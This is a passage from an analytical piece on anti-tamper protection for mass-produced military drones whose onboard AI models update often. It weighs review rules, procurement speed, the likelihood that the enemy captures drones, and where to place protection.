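Department guidance calls for programs to reassess CPI whenever software changes, which would mean 52 reassessments a year for a model that changes weekly. Independent evaluators couldn't examine the drone's protections that often. An AT plan could instead approve limits in advance. New weights would need no further review as long as they used the same storage, keys and class of training data, and their performance stayed below the CPI threshold. A model that crossed the threshold, or that engineers had trained on more sensitive images, would need a full review. The public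 policy documents don't describe this kind of arrangement, but without one, a program would have to choose between updating its models often and following the guidance.

### The case for speed and the case for protection

Officials running the drone program mostly talk about price and speed. Travis Metz, its manager, told senators in March that it aimed to lower unit prices and give troops enough "consumable drones" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The department wrote in its notice for the first round, reproduced by SAM Daily, that traditional requirements and timelines had not met its forces' needs.

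Neither statement is about anti-tamper, but the same argument applies to it. A soldier who needs a drone this month isn't helped by a protected one that arrives next year. It is also hard to justify spending $120 million to keep a secret that the enemy may not be able to use before the next update. On this view, programs should protect a few items that really matter and leave the rest to ordinary commercial security.

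The opposing argument starts from the number of losses. In the first Gauntlet, officials said, only 24 percent of the drones managed to reach 10 kilometers. The drones have improved since then, and all 11 models that the department tested at long distance in the second Gauntlet reached 15 kilometers, according to Harper. Jamming, flat batteries and dud warheads will still bring some down in one piece. Even if the enemy recovers only one usable drone in 10,000, the chance that he gets at least one out of 60,000 is

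1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8 percent

If an adversary recovers one in a hundred of a program's 60,000 computers, he has 600 to practice on, and a tamper response that works 99 times in 100 will fail on about six of them. Hal Aldridge, Secmation's chief executive, accepts that troops need small systems now but argues that designers have to think about security from the start. He has an interest in saying so because he sells security products, but he is right that a program can't easily add a protected key store after it has bought 60,000 computers without one.

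Near-certain capture is a reason to strengthen protection on drones that carry something valuable and to skip it on drones that don't. For a $3,500 drone, it is usually cheaper to keep valuable models off it, turn on the security features already in its chip, and put the expensive protection in the ground station. Keeping valuable models off the drone becomes harder as jamming improves, because a drone that loses contact with its operator needs a better model on board.
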